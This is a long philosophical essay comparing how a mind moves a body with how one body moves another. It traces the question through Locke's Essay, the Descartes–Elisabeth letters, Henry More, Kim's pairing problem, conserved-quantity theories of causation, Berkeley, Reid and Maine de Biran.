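# How a mind moves a body and how one body moves another: which we understand better, and what follows for agency

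## What Locke claimed about thought, impulse and active power

A mind moves a body when a person decides to raise a hand and the hand goes up, and one body moves another when a billiard ball rolls into a second ball and the second ball moves off. Both are common, and hardly anyone doubts that they happen. Philosophers of causation and action have disagreed about which we understand better, and about what follows for agency, which is the difference between a thing that acts and a thing that other things merely push about.

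In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke held that we are equally ignorant of how a push moves a body and of how a thought does. He also thought that our own willing gives us a better idea of what it is to make a change than colliding bodies do. He wondered, without committing himself, whether matter has any power to make changes at all. Each of these claims needs its own support, which Locke does not always provide, though readers often infer one claim from another.

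### The billiard ball and the finger

Locke believed that all our ideas come either from sensation, meaning what we take in through the senses, or from reflection, meaning the mind's notice of its own operations. In *Of Power*, the twenty-first chapter of the Essay's second book, he asks where we get the idea of power. He starts from the changes we observe. We notice that the same changes follow from the same things, and we come to think of one thing as able to make a change and another as able to undergo it. Locke calls the first ability active power and the second passive power. Fire, for example, has the active power to melt gold, and gold has the passive power to be melted.

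In everyday talk, then, fire, the sun and a magnet that draws iron all have active powers. Locke accepts this usage but warns that such powers may not be "so truly active" as we hastily suppose. In his stricter sense, a thing has active power only if it can begin a change, rather than just pass on a change from something else.

Locke's argument for looking inward starts from the claims that all power has to do with action and that we have ideas of only two sorts of action, thinking and motion. Watching bodies gives us no idea of thinking, so the remaining question is whether it gives us an idea of the beginning of motion. A ball at rest gives us none. A ball that rolls because a cue struck it is undergoing something, not doing something; Locke calls this "bare passion", using "passion" in its old sense, as the opposite of action. If the ball goes on to hit another, it loses as much motion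 as the other gains, so we have only watched a transfer. For example, when a moving ball hits an equal ball at rest head on, the first more or less stops and the second leaves at about the same speed. Elsewhere Locke calls this "borrowed motion", motion that a thing has received from something else and only passes on.

Locke also compares a body's continued motion with a change in its shape. A blow can cause both. Nobody would say the body acts by staying dented, and Locke sees little more reason to say it acts by continuing to move.

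Locke thinks we get the idea of a motion beginning by noticing that we can move parts of our bodies that were at rest just by willing it, "barely by a thought of the mind". He calls this willing volition, an act by which the mind knowingly directs a thought or a movement, or holds it back. Volition is more than preference, since a man may prefer flying to walking yet never will to fly. It also doesn't always produce movement. A man with palsy may will his legs to move while they stay still, and a man in a convulsion may strike his friend without willing it. So Locke is appealing to the ordinary case, in which someone wills a movement and it follows.

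Locke does not press the point very hard. He is content to let anyone think that watching bodies push one another gives them a clear idea of power, because sensation is one of the two sources of ideas his theory allows. He only thinks it worth considering whether reflection gives us a clearer idea.

Later in the same chapter, Locke says that the mind determines the will, and that what moves the mind to will one thing rather than another is uneasiness, the discomfort of wanting something one lacks. The drunkard knows that he is losing his health and money, but the uneasiness of missing his companions takes him to the tavern anyway. If uneasiness sets off the willing, it is fair to ask why the willing counts as a beginning of motion and the rolling ball's push does not. Locke offers no test for telling an active cause from one that merely passes something on.

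### Spirit, body and the quarrel with Hobbes

Locke returns to the comparison two chapters later, in II.xxiii, for a different purpose. That chapter is about our ideas of substances, the things that have qualities, such as gold, a horse, matter or a mind. "Spirit" is the early modern word for a thing that thinks and wills, which most writers took to be immaterial. Hall observes in *The Concept of Spirit in Locke's Essay* that Locke often uses the word to mean what we now call "mind", and that when applied to human beings it has the same role as "soul". God and the angels are also spirits. Locke takes the soul's connection with the body literally enough to hold that a man's soul changes place with him in the coach between Oxford and London.

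Locke gives body and spirit two leading properties each. Body has solid parts that hold together, and a power of communicating motion by impulse, his word for one body pushing another on contact. (He does not mean the measured quantity physicists call impulse, which is force multiplied by time.) The properties of spirit are thinking and a power of moving body by thought. Locke then asks whether our idea of body or our idea of spirit is more obscure.

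According to Duncan (2023), in *Locke and His Critics on the Possibility of Material Minds*, one of Locke's main aims in the chapter is to block an argument for materialism, here the view that there are no immaterial minds. The materialist argues that we ought not to believe in immaterial spirits because the idea of one is obscure, perhaps even incoherent. Duncan traces the dispute back to Thomas Hobbes, who held that the words "incorporeal substance" signify nothing, and to the Cambridge philosopher Henry More, who replied in a work published in 1659 that a spirit is no harder to conceive than a body. Locke adopts More's reply. He only has to persuade the materialist, who already believes in bodies, that bodies are just as puzzling as spirits, and he can do this without explaining how spirits work.

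Locke's comparison of the obscurities in our ideas of spirit and body works well against someone who rejects spirits because he cannot see how they would operate, since to be consistent he must worry about bodies too. It works less well against Hobbes. As Duncan points out, Hobbes objected to incorporeal things, not to thinking things, and in this chapter Locke tends to run the two together. Edward Stillingfleet, the Bishop of Worcester, pressed much the same point on Locke in 1697. A thinking substance is a spirit in Locke's sense, but Stillingfleet was asking whether matter can think. Locke seems to have felt the difference at some stage, since several passages that have plain "spirit" in the first edition have "immaterial spirit" in later ones. He also has something of an answer to Hobbes in section 32, where he argues that the ideas of thinking and solidity are simple and independent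 of each other, so a thing can think and not be solid without contradiction. But that argument is about consistency, and the comparison of obscurities adds nothing to it.

### How the parts of a body hold together

Locke discusses cohesion in sections 23 to 27, before he turns to motion. He replies to critics who say they do not know how they think that they do not know how they are extended either. A body takes up space only because its solid parts hold together, and nobody can explain why they do.

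The prevailing explanation of cohesion was that air presses on things from all sides and keeps their parts in place. Locke allows that this may explain the cohesion of things coarser than air. But a particle of air also has parts, and air pressure cannot hold those together. A finer fluid, the aether, might press the parts of each air particle together, but then something else would have to do the same for the particles of aether.

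Locke's second objection to the idea that the pressure of a surrounding fluid alone holds bodies together comes from an experiment with two polished marbles. When their flat faces are together, the pressure makes them hard to pull straight apart, but it doesn't stop them sliding sideways, because the fluid moves into the space they leave. If pressure were the whole cause of cohesion, any body should come apart by sliding along any plane through its middle, but gold does not.

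Locke finds the cohesion of even ordinary matter mysterious. The parts of molten gold or brass are as loose as the sand in an hourglass, yet a few moments later the strongest arms cannot separate them. Water turns to ice on a cold night. He had heard of microscopes that magnified more than a hundred thousand times, but of nobody who claimed to have seen the particles of water through one. Even if someone made the great discovery of the cement that sticks them together, he says, we would still have to ask what holds the parts of the cement together. If matter is finite, something at the outer edge of the universe also has to keep the pressing fluid in. Locke asks what "conceivable hoops" could do that, and supposing that matter is infinite only raises a worse puzzle.

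These arguments differ in strength. The marbles argument counts only against explaining cohesion by pressure. The cement argument is more general, since it counts against any account that explains why large things cohere by appeal to small things that cohere. It is weaker against an account that appeals to forces between particles, though Locke could then ask how those forces work.

Locke's most important point for the comparison is his reply to readers who find this view perverse because we see the parts of bodies stick together every day. He answers that we also think and move our limbs every day. Both facts are plain, but in neither case do we understand the manner of operation, that is, how the cause brings about its effect.

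### A push and a thought

In section 28, Locke treats motion the same way. We know from daily experience that bodies move one another by impulse and that minds move bodies by thought. If we ask how, "we are equally in the dark". In the usual sort of collision, one body loses as much motion as the other gains, and all we can conceive is that motion has passed from one to the other. Locke finds this just as obscure as the way a thought moves or stops a limb. He does not say why, but presumably it is because motion is a state of a body and not a kind of stuff, and it is hard to see how a state could pass from one body to another. He adds that collisions in which the amount of motion increased, which people had observed or believed they had observed, would be even harder to understand.

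Editions disagree about the title of section 28. Some have "equally unintelligible", but the 1823 edition of *The Works of John Locke* has "equally intelligible", both in the margin and in the list of contents, where the title also covers section 29. Either title implies that we understand the two cases equally well, or equally badly. "Unintelligible" fits the body of section 28 better, since Locke says there that we are at a loss in both, though "intelligible" has some support from section 29, where he remarks that explaining one is as easy as explaining the other.

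After concluding that we understand how a mind moves a body no better or worse than how one body moves another, Locke immediately adds that the active power of moving is "much clearer in spirit than body". He argues that two bodies at rest side by side never give us the idea of a power in one to move the other, except by borrowed motion, whereas our own minds give us ideas of an active power of moving bodies every day. He therefore thinks it "worth our consideration" whether active power is the proper attribute of spirits and passive power that of matter. He had raised nearly the same possibility in *Of Power* but declined to pursue it there.

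In section 28 Locke develops the idea briefly. He says that God, as pure spirit, is only active and pure matter is only passive, so beings that are both active and passive presumably share in both natures. Since created spirits are both, he conjectures that they are "not totally separate from matter". Locke may have added these sentences in revision, as he added others in this chapter, but their scheme is already present in *Of Power*. He then drops the subject with "be that as it will" and returns to saying that thought and impulse are equally evident and equally incomprehensible. He does all this in a single paragraph, which must be a large part of why readers run these points together.

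### Three claims that come apart

The summary of *Locke on the Freedom of the Human Spirit* (2006), a chapter in a history of metaphysics before Kant, attributes to Locke the view that we conceive more clearly how we move our own bodies than how inert bodies move one another. As evidence, it cites lines from section 28 in which Locke denies that we know how either happens. Locke does think that willing has an advantage over collision, but the advantage is not that we know how willing works.

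Locke's two claims are consistent, because a person can have an idea of where a motion begins without knowing how it is produced. A householder may know that water enters his house at the main, not at the kitchen tap, and have no notion of what a pump does. Similarly, a person may have an idea of a motion starting from his own will, and no idea of how his willing moves his arm. Locke can therefore hold that we are equally ignorant of how minds and bodies produce motion, and still hold that willing gives us a better idea of the beginning of motion than impulse does.

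It is still an open question how good the idea of a beginning is. A man who raises his finger notices that nobody pushed it, but he does not notice that his willing had no earlier cause, and given what Locke says about uneasiness, it probably had one. So the experience supports the claim that the mind seems to begin the motion, but does not by itself support the stronger claim that it really does.

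The suggestion that matter is wholly passive needs further support, and neither of the other claims provides it. If willing does give us the clearer idea of active power, that is a fact about where our ideas come from. Locke himself says in *Of Power* that he is explaining how we come by the idea, not the origin of power. Bodies might have active powers that never appear to us as active. Locke could not rule this out, since he says in II.xxiii.9 that he does not doubt familiar bodies can cause "a thousand changes" in one another that we never suspect.

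If our ignorance of the manner of operation bears on the suggestion that body lacks the power to begin a motion, it counts against it. Locke insists that we know the substance of body no better than the substance of spirit, and someone who does not know what body is can hardly claim that it lacks this power.

In his best-known remark about materialism (IV.iii.6), Locke says that for all we can tell, God may have given some systems of matter the power to think. Duncan adds that Locke appears to have believed something similar about animals, attributing their ability to sense to a power God had added to their matter. Locke told Stillingfleet that it was in the highest degree probable, though not certain, that humans have an immaterial soul. But if a material thing could think and will, it could have whatever active power willing involves, and active power would not belong only to immaterial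 spirits. One could save the conjecture that only spirits have active power by letting "spirit" cover anything that thinks, whatever it consists of. The contrast would then be between thinking and unthinking things, and would no longer imply that matter as such is passive. Newton's work on gravity later led Locke to give up the idea that bodies act only by impulse.

The remaining claim is a conjecture, and Locke words it as one. It places God at the top, inert matter at the bottom and us in between. Readers may find it persuasive more because this theological order is attractive than because of any argument.

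### What "clearer" can mean

Locke considers neither case clearer than the other, if "clear" means that we have an idea of it from experience. We get the idea of a push through the senses and the idea of willing a movement through reflection, and he regards both ideas as clear and distinct.

Someone who says we understand one case better may mean instead that we know how it works and could explain how the cause produces the effect. Locke treats the two cases as equal in this sense too, but because we have no such knowledge of either. This verdict is the one that later discoveries could overturn, since we might learn much more about how collisions work than about how decisions do, or the reverse.

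Alternatively, Locke may mean that we know where the change begins. He treats willing as better understood than impulse only in this sense. His reason is that a struck ball gets its motion from something else, while a willed movement seems not to.

An argument that we understand contact between bodies better than the will's control of the body may be sound and still not undermine Locke's preference for willing, if the argument is about how motion is produced and Locke was talking about where it starts. For example, a physicist might describe a collision in full detail and have no opinion about where its motion started, while a child who has never heard of nerves may be quite certain that she, and nobody else, lifted her arm.

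## The view that contact between bodies is the clearer case

Many seventeenth-century natural philosophers found the mind's influence on the body mysterious but thought a push was about as plain as anything in nature. The mechanists among them therefore tried to explain magnetism, heat and light as pushes by particles too small to see. Locke reasoned the same way in the Essay, though later in the same book he wrote that nobody can say how one body moves another, any more than how a thought moves a limb.

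### Why a body has to touch what it moves

In the first edition, at II.viii.11, Locke says that bodies operate on one another "manifestly by impulse and nothing else". He argues that we cannot conceive of a body operating on what it does not touch, because that would be to imagine it operating where it is not. Nor, he says, can we conceive of a body operating on what it does touch in any way except by motion.

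Locke applies this at once to the senses. A person can see the shape of a thing some way off, though the thing does not touch the eye. So tiny bodies must travel from it to the eye and start a motion there, which the nerves or "animal spirits" (a fine fluid once thought to run through the nerves) carry to the brain. The blue and the scent of a violet reach us in the same way. When one body seems to act on another at a distance, the mechanist looks for a hidden chain of contacts. *Natura e origine del movimento in Locke* (Lotti 2020) traces how Locke adopted this hypothesis and revised it after Newton.

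Locke's first reason is weaker than it sounds. He equates operating on a distant thing with operating where one is not, which is right only if a cause has to be in the same place as its effect. Someone who believes in action at a distance will say that a magnet can move iron from a distance without being where the iron is. That may be false, but it isn't absurd in the way that being in two places at once is.

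Solidity provides a better reason for thinking contact intelligible. The French philosopher René Descartes identified body with extension, or taking up space. In an April 1649 letter to Henry More, which More published in *Henrici Mori Epistolae Quatuor ad Renatum Des-Cartes*, Descartes argued that we cannot understand how one part of an extended thing could penetrate another of equal size unless some of the extension ceased to exist. If he was right, a ball rolling towards a place that another ball occupies cannot enter it while the other ball remains there. Anyone who knows what a solid body is can see in advance that the first ball must stop or turn aside, or the second must move out of its way.

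Willing has nothing comparable. When Locke's man with palsy wills his legs to move and they stay still, nothing impossible has happened, and we couldn't have predicted whether his legs would move just by thinking about what willing is. This is probably the best argument for the view that contact between bodies is the clearer case.

Solidity rules out only one outcome, though, in which both balls end up in the same place. The first ball could still stop dead while the second stays still. To explain why the second ball moves, the mechanist has to add something about what it gets from the first.

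### Elisabeth's question

Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia raised the contrast between pushing and willing in a letter to Descartes on 6 May 1643. Descartes held that the soul is only a thinking thing, with no extension. Elisabeth asked how such a thing could affect the animal spirits and so bring about voluntary actions. *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth* (2017) contains their letters in a modernised English version by Jonathan Bennett.

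Elisabeth of Bohemia reasoned that how a thing moves depends on how much something pushes it, on the manner of the push, or on the texture and shape of the surface that pushes it. Pushing requires contact, and only an extended thing has a surface with texture and shape. The soul, as Descartes described it, has no extension, and it seemed to her that an immaterial thing can't touch anything.

Elisabeth based her objection on a list of the things that determine how a body moves, not just on a sense that the soul is strange. A follower of Descartes's physics could hardly dispute the list, and the soul met none of its conditions. But she had compiled it from cases in which one body pushes another. Descartes made use of the possibility that the list was complete for those cases and still left out some other way of setting a body in motion.

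She also asked for a definition of the soul that would tell her what it is, and not only that it thinks. *Elisabeth of Bohemia on the Soul* observes that most scholars have followed Descartes in treating interaction as the core of her objections, or even the whole of them, and it tries to look further. Her request for a definition still bears on interaction. If all we know about a thing is that it thinks, we have little basis for judging whether it could move an arm, which is as much a reason to doubt a confident "no" as a confident "yes".

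### What Descartes's replies achieve

Descartes answered on 21 May that all our knowledge rests on a few basic notions, each of which we can understand only through itself. For body we have the notion of extension, for the soul that of thought, and for the two together that of their union, on which the soul's power to move the body depends. He thought people mistakenly picture the soul's action on the body as a kind of collision because the senses have made shapes and movements much more familiar to them than anything else.

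This reply weakens the claim that a soul could not move a body, since Elisabeth had assumed that all moving is a kind of pushing. But it does not explain how a soul moves a body. It is also a rather easy reply to make, because the defender of any obscure influence, such as an astrologer, could call his own notion basic and refuse to explain it further.

Descartes had some evidence that the notion of union is a real one. In June he wrote that people who never theorise and use only their senses have no doubt that the soul moves the body. He said that we learn this from ordinary life and conversation, not from meditation, and claimed to spend no more than a few hours a year on thoughts that involve the intellect alone. He added that the mind cannot clearly conceive of the soul as distinct from the body and united with it at the same time, since that would mean conceiving of them as both two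 things and one.

Elisabeth replied on 1 July that she knew from her senses that her soul moved her body, but had learned nothing about how it did so from the senses, the intellect or the imagination. She drew this distinction between whether the soul moves the body and how it does so more than forty years before Locke's Essay. No reply from Descartes to this letter has been found.

Descartes's comparison with heaviness was more ambitious. Scholastic philosophers had treated a stone's weight as a real quality, distinct from the stone, that carries the stone towards the centre of the earth. Descartes thought this was bad physics, but he pointed out that people who believed it had no difficulty conceiving how weight moved the stone, though they never imagined it pressing on the stone with a surface of its own, like a hand. He concluded that we already have an idea of something moving a body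 without touching it, and that nature gave us this idea for thinking about the soul, but we misapply it to weight.

Elisabeth was not impressed. If physics shows that weight does not work in this way, she asked, why should the old idea persuade her that an immaterial thing can push a body, when it might just as well confirm that none can? The idea might be a fiction that people had made up because they did not know what really moves rocks downwards. She seems to have the better of this exchange. Descartes had shown that people can believe in motion without contact and feel no puzzlement. That is a fact about people, and the example he chose was one in which, by his own account, they were mistaken. (Gravity later gave his side a much better example, though not one he could have welcomed.)

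Elisabeth said she would sooner grant that the soul is material and takes up space than that something immaterial could move a body. Descartes told her to feel free to do so, since that is only to think of the soul as united to the body. Henry More took the soul's extension literally. He accepted a version of the mechanists' principle, writing to Descartes in March 1649 that nothing, corporeal or incorporeal, can act on another thing except "by applying its essence to it". He inferred that souls, angels and God must be extended and present wherever they act.

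So the rule that a thing cannot act where it is not excludes souls that have no location, but not immaterial souls in general. But More's souls can pass through matter, and it is not obvious how something that passes through a ball could push it. More had asked Descartes how a soul could be joined to a body, "lacking as it does particles shaped like hooks or branches", and the question is no easier to answer for a soul that has a size.

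In his reply to More in April, Descartes denied that a cause of motion has to resemble what it moves. He wrote that a philosopher may believe that God moves bodies without believing that God is a body, and may suppose something similar about other incorporeal things. This is a fair point against More or Elisabeth, who both believed in God, though an atheist can ignore it. But Descartes then admitted that the only idea he could find of how God or an angel moves matter came from his awareness of moving his own body by thought. The appeal to God may therefore show a believer that an immaterial thing can move a body, but it cannot explain more clearly how, since the only model for it is the case that Elisabeth found obscure.

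### Two guns and two souls

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim revived the complaint in a form that doesn't depend on seventeenth-century physics. Spackman (2013) lists Kim's "pairing problem" as a difficulty for Cartesian dualism separate from Elisabeth's. Elisabeth asked how a soul could move any body at all, while Kim asked what would make it move one particular body rather than another.

Suppose two people fire guns at the same moment and two other people fall dead. Spatial facts settle which shot killed which victim. Each gun was at a certain distance from its victim and pointed in a certain direction, and we could follow each bullet along its path. Now suppose that two souls, exactly alike, perform exactly the same act of will at the same moment, and one arm goes up. Something must make it true that the first soul raised the arm and the second did not. Since the souls do not differ in themselves,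 it must be some relation that only the first has to the arm. But if souls are not in space, neither is nearer to the arm, points at it, or has a path leading to it.

An obvious answer is that the first soul was thinking about this arm. Kim replied that a mind can think about a particular object only if it is already causally connected to it, for example through perception, so the answer assumes what it should explain. He also considered giving souls locations. The problem would then return unless something prevented two souls from occupying the same point, and souls that excluded one another from places would be hard to distinguish from material things.

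Andrew Bailey, Joshua Rasmussen and Luke Van Horn replied in *No Pairing Problem* (2011). They thought the argument relied on two premises that were open to doubt, that causation requires a spatial relation and that souls cannot be in space. They offered counter-arguments to the first and also pointed out what accepting it would commit us to. Biola University's *Why does my soul act on my particular body* mentions one of their cases, the initial singularity of the standard Big Bang model. If causation always requires a spatial relation, nothing outside space can have caused that singularity. Perhaps nothing did, but a thought experiment about two guns would be an odd way to decide the question.

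Biola University also reports the philosopher Gregory Ganssle's suggestion that when God acts, what he wills may be enough to pair his act with its effect. God could not will the Red Sea to part and find that the Mediterranean had parted instead. This works because a perfect will cannot fail. Locke's example of palsy shows that a human will can, so what a man wills cannot be all that connects his willing to his leg's movement.

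Other replies start from a different conception of the soul. In *Kim and the Pairing Problem for Dualism*, Hyde (2023) defends a dualism taken from Thomas Aquinas, together with agent causation, the view that the cause is the person or thing itself rather than an event in it. Aquinas thought of the soul as the form of a living body, which makes it the living thing it is. If he is right, there may be no separate question about which body a soul belongs to, but defenders of this view must then explain what sort of thing a form is and how it moves anything.

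A dualist could also say that a basic law links this soul to this body. Kim's argument does not rule out such laws, though they would be unlike any we know, since the laws of physics do not refer to particular individuals. The pairing problem therefore does not refute dualism, but it does identify a real advantage of collisions, since we can usually find out which ball hit which and say what makes that so.

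However, the pairing problem and Elisabeth's problem about contact are objections to the theory that minds are immaterial, not to our understanding of willing as such. If deciding to raise an arm happens in a brain, then it has a place, and nerves run from there to the arm, so neither problem arises for a materialist. A person could fully accept both objections and still think that we understand how decisions move arms about as well as we understand how balls move balls.

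### Causation as the exchange of a conserved quantity

Descartes and Locke both describe a collision as one body losing motion and another gaining it. Some twentieth-century philosophers turned this description into a theory of causation in general, with physics supplying a more exact idea of what bodies lose and gain. A conserved quantity is one whose total stays the same in any system that nothing outside interferes with. Energy is one, and momentum, which for an ordinary body is its mass multiplied by its velocity, is another. In a collision between two bodies that nothing else affects,

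Δp₁ = −Δp₂,

where Δp₁ and Δp₂ are the changes of momentum of the first and second body. Whatever one loses, the other gains.

David Fair, in *Causation and the Flow of Energy* (1979), proposed that causation is the transfer of energy or momentum from cause to effect. Wesley Salmon asked what separates real causal processes from things that only look like them. When a lamp turns in the middle of a round room, a spot of light runs along the wall. The lamp produces the spot at each moment, so the spot at one moment does not produce the spot at the next. If someone tints the spot by holding red glass against the wall, it turns white again once it passes the glass. If they hold the glass in the beam near the lamp instead, the light stays red all the way to the wall. Salmon first explained the difference by the ability to carry a mark, such as the red tint, and later, following Phil Dowe, by conserved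 quantities.

Dowe set out his own version at length in *Physical Causation* (2000). On this account, a causal process is the history of an object that possesses a conserved quantity, and a causal interaction occurs where such histories meet and the objects exchange some of that quantity. The light travelling from the lamp has energy, but the spot on the wall, treated as a single moving thing, has none of its own.

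This theory gives those who find collisions clearer an account of what the second ball gets from the first, which solidity could not provide. It also seems to count against Descartes's soul, which has no mass, velocity or energy to exchange. But Fair and Dowe were trying to describe causation in the world that physics describes. Someone who believes in immaterial souls will deny that this world includes every cause, and so has no reason to accept the theory as an account of all causation. And if a decision is an event in the brain, the theory applies to it just as it does to a push, because nerves and muscles exchange energy too. Some causes also seem to work by removing an obstacle rather than by transferring anything, and a later section discusses them.

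### Whether a state can pass from one thing to another

More had raised the most awkward objection to such a theory long before anyone proposed it. He wrote to Descartes on 23 July 1649 that if motion is a mode of a body (a way the body is, like its shape), then it should be no more able than shape to pass to another body, because a mode cannot exist without the thing it belongs to. He also asked whether a moving body that hits a smaller one and carries it along, slowing down as it does so, takes on some of the other's rest in exchange for the motion it gives.

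Margaret Cavendish argued along similar lines in her *Philosophical Letters* (1664). She held that motion cannot pass from one body to another unless some matter goes with it, in which case a hand that moved things all day would gradually lose its substance. People who worked on the laws of collision had some of the same doubts. According to Lotti, William Neile complained in the Royal Society's debates at the end of 1668 that the basic concepts in those laws were undefined, and maintained that the natures of motion and rest were unknown. Neile's father had proposed Locke for membership in the Society, which Locke joined that November.

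Descartes drafted an answer to More but died before he finished it. He agreed that motion, as a mode, cannot pass from one body to another, and denied that he had ever written that it did. He held that the force that impels the parts of matter stays constant and applies to different parts at different times, according to laws. He added that the moving power might be God's own or might belong to a created substance such as our mind. More was not satisfied and cited the *Principles of Philosophy*, II.40, where Descartes describes a body as losing as much motion as it gives to the other. He said that the force seemed to him no different from the motion.

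If Fair's word "transfer" means that a particular portion of momentum leaves one ball and turns up in the other, momentum does not escape the objection. Momentum is as much a state of a body as speed is, and nobody can label a portion of it and identify it afterwards. More's question about rest also has a modern counterpart, because momentum has a direction. When a moving ball strikes one at rest, we can equally say that the moving ball gave the resting one some forward momentum or that the resting ball gave the moving one some backward momentum, and the equation is the same in both cases.

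Dowe's version avoids this problem, because by an exchange he means only that the quantity changes in each of the two objects, in accordance with a conservation law. Nothing has to travel between them. A payment between two accounts at the same bank is similar, since one balance falls and the other rises by the same amount. But we can explain why the balances change together by describing the bank's clerks and computers, whereas with the balls we learn only that there is a law that the quantities do so. The law lets us calculate a great deal, but it doesn't give us the manner of operation that Locke said we lacked.

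Physics can make the law more local. The quantity in a small region changes only by what flows across the region's boundary, which physicists write as

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·**J** = 0,

where ρ is the amount per unit of volume and **J** is the flow. Momentum or energy cannot vanish here and reappear over there without crossing the space between. This is perhaps the nearest thing in modern physics to the rule that a body cannot act where it is not, and it supports the mechanists' feeling that contact, or something like it, matters. But "flow" here again means that neighbouring regions change in step. Someone who was puzzled about how two balls could do that may be just as puzzled about two neighbouring regions.

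A collision is easier to follow than the action of an unextended soul because we can trace it through space, pair each cause with its effect and calculate the quantities involved. But we are not much closer than Locke was to explaining why a change in one thing should bring about a change in another.

More's own solution was to give up the idea that motion passes from one body to another. He proposed that when one body strikes another, the second is "awakened into motion" and moves itself, much as something may prompt a soul to think. Descartes found this "downright amusing". More had begun with the supposedly plain case of one body pushing another, but he could make sense of it only by comparing it to a mind.

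## The view that the mind's power over the body is the clearer case

Henry More openly drew on our own experience of acting when he supposed that a struck ball wakes up and moves itself. Some later philosophers held that anyone who thinks of one body as acting on another does much the same. They thought we know what it is to make something happen because we do it whenever we raise an arm. In a collision, on their view, we see only one ball stop and another start, and we read into this the kind of doing we know from our own case.

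The Irish philosopher George Berkeley, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, the French philosopher Maine de Biran and the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm all defended some version of this. Their arguments differ a good deal, but six steps cover most of what they share and the main point on which they divide:

1. We have an idea of one thing making another happen, which is more than the idea of one thing happening after another.
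2. We do not get this idea from watching bodies, because we perceive only a series of changes in them.
3. We do get it from our own voluntary actions.
4. So if we understand at all what it is for a body to make something happen, we understand it by comparison with what we do.
5. Only a thing that can will, and that has some understanding of what it wills, could have the power to make something happen.
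6. So bodies that cannot think or will have no such power.

Steps 1 to 4 are about where we get an idea, while 5 and 6 are about which things have power. Locke came close to accepting 4 and wondered about 6, but he gave no argument for 5. Strictly, 4 also requires that the idea have no other source, such as reason. Reid could not take this for granted, because he thought that reason can give us new ideas, including the idea of reasoning.

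### What we perceive in bodies

Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), holds that the things we perceive, including bodies, are collections of ideas and exist only in minds. He argues that an idea has nothing hidden in it, so we would find any power it contained by looking. He thinks we find none, and concludes that ideas are wholly inactive and that no idea can change another. The shape and motion of tiny particles therefore cannot give us a sensation of blue, although Locke claimed that this happens when we see a violet. Yet our ideas keep changing, and Berkeley assumes that something must change them. Since he has ruled out ideas and denies that there is any material substance, he infers that the cause is a spirit.

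Someone who believes that billiard balls exist when nobody perceives them can reject this argument, because a ball might then have features that we never perceive, and its power might be one of them. Berkeley argues more cautiously in *De Motu* (1721), a Latin essay on motion that Douglas Jesseph has translated in an edition with *The Analyst*. According to Downing (1995), in *Berkeley's case against realism about dynamics*, Berkeley hoped the essay would win a prize from the Paris Academy of Sciences, and he took care to keep his denial of matter out of the argument.

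In *De Motu* Berkeley asks us to go through the known qualities of bodies, such as extension, solidity and shape, and see whether any of them includes a power to produce motion. He thinks none does, and that gravity is no exception. When we hold up something heavy we feel effort and fatigue, and when we let go we see it speed up towards the earth, but we perceive nothing that makes it fall. Physicists of the time wrote about the "effort" or "striving" of bodies. Berkeley objects that such words properly apply only to living things and are metaphors when used of anything else.

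Berkeley accepted that "force" and "attraction" are useful words for calculating. Newton held that an impressed force does not remain in a body once it has acted, and the Italian physicist Evangelista Torricelli held that it does, yet both got the right results. As Downing points out, this disagreement alone would not show that forces are unreal. But Berkeley already had other reasons to think that the word "force" names nothing in bodies, and if he was right, it is no surprise that two incompatible accounts of force work equally well.

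Berkeley treats collisions similarly. He thinks it makes no difference whether we say that motion passes from the first ball to the second or that it stops in the first and begins anew in the second, since either way we understand only that one ball loses motion and the other gains it. More had asked how a state of one thing could pass to another, and Berkeley in effect answers that we need not suppose it does.

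Reid reached a similar conclusion about natural science in his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), the first of which Jonathan Bennett modernised as *Active Power in General* (2004). Reid describes three people who want to know why a ship's compass needle moves when a magnet comes near. The sailor says the magnet is the cause, because the needle stops moving when somebody takes it away. A follower of Descartes pities him and says that a stream of very fine matter flows out of the magnet and pushes the needle. A Newtonian asks for evidence of the stream and finds none. He admits that he does not know the real cause, and thinks his job is only to find the laws by which such movements happen.

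Reid thinks the Newtonian knows the most. He holds that a law is a rule according to which something acts, and that a rule does nothing by itself, just as the rules of navigation do not steer a ship. Even if physicists had a law for everything we observe, they would not have found the efficient cause of any event, meaning the thing that produces it.

Reid would presumably say the same about Dowe's account of collisions. Someone who believes that causing is just the exchange of a conserved quantity will answer that the physicist has found the cause and there is nothing more to look for. To defend his complaint, Reid has to show that we already have an idea of something more, and that we didn't get it from watching bodies.

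### What we notice in ourselves

Berkeley finds activity in his own imagination. He can call up an idea whenever he likes and replace it with another, and this takes "no more than willing". He adds that when we talk of agents that do not think, "we only amuse ourselves with words".

Imagining is a convenient example because no nerves or muscles come between the willing and the picture, but it is less helpful for understanding how a mind moves a body. Berkeley says that the ideas we get through the senses do not depend on our wills in this way. When he opens his eyes in daylight, he cannot choose what he sees, so he infers that some other spirit gives him these ideas. But when a man raises his arm, the sight and feel of it going up also come to him through the senses, and it is hard to say what his willing contributes to them. In *De Motu* Berkeley says only that we know from experience that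 our minds can start and stop the motion of our limbs, "whatever the ultimate explanation of this may be".

Reid denies that we are conscious of power at all, even our own. A man who has become paralysed in his sleep does not know when he wakes that he can no longer speak. However closely he attends to his own mind, he will not find out until he tries. So we are conscious of willing and trying, but we have to infer the power.

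Reid compares our idea of power to a librarian's idea of a book requested by its location, such as the tenth book on the tenth shelf of a certain stack. The librarian can pick out the book without knowing its author, subject or language. In the same way, we pick out a power by its effect and by the will to produce that effect, without knowing what the power is in itself. Reid still thinks this is the best idea of power we have. He understands an efficient cause as something that stands to its effect as we stand to our voluntary actions. He thinks we very likely get this idea in childhood from the conviction that we produce our own movements, though he says he cannot be certain.

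He finds some support in language. Every language he knows of has active and passive verbs, and people say that the wind blows and the sea rages. He suggests that such phrases date from a time when people believed the wind and the sea were alive. They believed this, he thinks, because they attributed to other things the activity they knew in themselves, as a little girl attributes her own feelings to her doll. This is rather weak evidence for 3. A girl might treat her doll as a person because she spends her days among people, wherever her idea of causing came from.

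Maine de Biran (1766–1824) thought that felt effort ties willing and movement together in the experience of acting. When a man moves his arm, on Biran's account, he feels his effort and the resistance of his muscles in a single experience, rather than noticing a willing and then a separate movement. In that experience he knows himself as a cause. Biran was partly answering the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who had denied that we feel our power to move our bodies.

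Effort has one advantage over bare willing as a source for the idea of causing, because we can easily see how to extend it to collisions. Anyone who has pushed against a stuck door knows what pushing feels like, and may imagine that a rolling ball does something similar. But a man can strain at a door that never moves, and he usually feels the effort most when he is failing. So effort seems to show that he is trying, not that he is having any effect.

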